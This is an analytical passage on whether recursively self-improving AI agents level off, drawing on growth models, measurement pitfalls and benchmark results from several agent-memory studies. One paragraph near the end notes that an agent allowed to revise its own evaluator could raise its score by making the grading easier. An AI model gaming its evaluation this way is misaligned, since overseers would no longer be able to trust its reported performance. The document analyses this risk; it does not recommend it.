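Suppose an agent improves in rounds, and each round gains *r* times as much as the one before. If the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots + gr^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

for any *r* other than 1. When *r* is less than 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) and never passes it. The table starts from a first gain of 10 points.

| *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
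|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 33.6 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | None |

An agent can improve recursively and still level off. Suppose the first round gains 10 points and the improver gets 20% better each round, so ρ is 1.2. Suppose also that the remaining problems get harder, so that an unchanged improver would gain only 60% as much each round as in the round before. Each gain is then 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times the previous one, which is *r*, and the total approaches about 36 points. With an unchanged improver it would approach 25, so recursion adds about 11 points without making growth explosive.

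Measuring *r* from test scores is hard because most scores can't exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 60% and halves its errors every round scores 80%, 90% and then 95%. Its gains of 20, 10 and 5 points suggest an *r* of 0.5, although it removes the same share of its errors each time. An agent with an *r* of 1, also starting at 60%, would reach 100% after four gains of 10 points.

Scores can also make steady improvement look like it is accelerating. Suppose an agent has to get all five steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its success rate goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The gains grow only because the success rate is the product of the five reliabilities.

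A better measure would have no maximum that the agent could soon reach, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers could also count how many examples the agent needs to learn a new rule, though that number can't go below one. They can also switch to harder tasks as the agent improves, provided they run every earlier version of the agent on the new tasks too.

### Whether improvement levels off

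Recuris gives the best data for estimating *r* because it tested several rounds on the same 86 unseen tasks. The starting score was 54.1%.

| Run | First round | Second round | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9.0 | +2.9 | No change in round 3 |
| B | +10.5 | +0.3 | 7.0 points lower by round 4 |
| C | +10.5 | +7.0 | 8.1 points lower at the end |

Across the three runs, the second gain averaged about a third of the first. If that ratio continued, a first gain of 10 points would lead to a total gain of about 15 points. The scores were still below 72%, so the ceiling of 100% doesn't explain the slowdown. In run B, the later drop came from a fault that stopped the agent from using any of its skills.

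This estimate is very rough because two tests of the same unchanged memory can differ by about seven points, as much as the biggest second gain. The improver also stayed the same, so the estimate shows how quickly an unchanging improver used up the available fixes, and a recursive system would have to do better.

There is little sign so far that improvements to the learning procedure compound. Wang and colleagues also ran MetaSkill-Evolve for one more iteration, which revised the five files a third time. Its score on OfficeQA fell from 55.3% after the second revision to 48.9% after the third, and its scores on the other two benchmarks fell too. These drops may be chance differences between runs, but if the improvements compounded, another round ought to have raised the scores.

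Improvement may level off because the model is frozen. Yang and colleagues traced the causes of 159 wrong answers from the development of Reglos. In 31%, the model chose the wrong option even though the right evidence was in its context window. In another 48%, the user had never stated the fact the question depended on, so no memory could have supplied it. Only 20% came from failing to save or find something. Better instructions may help with some of the 31%, but fixing how the system saves and searches would leave most of the errors.

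An agent can also run out of new kinds of failure to learn from. Recuris made no measurable gain on two sets of airline tasks because few failures it could repair were left. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the tasks share no tools or policies, thirteen runs produced no edit that passed the acceptance test. One person's work may be even narrower than these benchmarks. Once the expense agent has learned the finance department's dozen rules, it has little left to learn from expense reports, however good its learning procedure is.

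A fixed evaluator causes a different problem, because smaller gains are harder to detect. Confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many test tasks. With an *r* of 0.5, the fifth gain is a sixteenth of the first, so confirming it takes about 256 times as many tasks as confirming the first. Recuris tested edits on only 10 to 14 development tasks, and nearly all the results that led it to reject an edit were within the noise. In a further run, it accepted every edit that fixed the failed task that had prompted it, and all three resulting versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the starting memory. The strict test may therefore have been rejecting good edits.

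Letting the agent revise the evaluator may not work, because the agent could raise its score by making the grading easier. People could enlarge the evaluator between rounds instead, but then the pace of improvement depends on them.

Improving the learning procedure may not help much if something else limits the agent. The two coding agents in Recuris shared no code, yet they produced much the same repair from the same sixteen failures. A newsletter article, *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, reports a similar finding from another study, in which the choice of model for updating the harness changed results by at most 3.1 points. Agents differed far more in how much they benefited from the update. However, Recuris compared two capable coding agents, and improving a weak one would presumably help more.

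The argument against levelling off is that the fixed parts will eventually change. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical agent that writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each of ten tasks a day. After 50 days, the memories fill half of a million-token context window. By then a better model is available, and it inherits the memories, improves them and compresses them to make room for more.

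Recuris shows that a new model can benefit from an old one's memory. Memory built from a mid-sized model's failures raised Claude Opus 5's score on the retail tasks from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 4.8 points, which could be chance. Some of these tasks were also used to build the memory.

Sharing lets a company that serves many users give its improver more kinds of failure to learn from than one user would encounter, and test each patch on more tasks. A patch such as the one for forgetting can then help people who never reported the problem. Sharing helps less with private rules, since another company's policy on breakfast does not apply to this user.

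Training weights can also bring further gains after changes to the harness or prompt. The last of the four harness changes in Reglos added half a point, and the later patch with the trained retriever added 4.3 points on the test users. Replacing the trained retriever with an untrained one reduced validation accuracy to 48.3%. Engram also found gains from training after optimising the prompt, but these came from a single round, so it is unclear whether a second would add as much.

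In the growth model, a better base model, a larger pool of users or a newly trained component supplies another first gain but doesn't necessarily raise *r*. If each new model supplied a first gain of 10 points and *r* stayed at a third, the agent would gain about 15 points per model release and then level off until the next one. *When Memories Get Good* similarly predicts that the real gains in intelligence will come from each new generation of models. The agent would keep improving for years under those conditions, at a pace set mostly by the companies that train its models.
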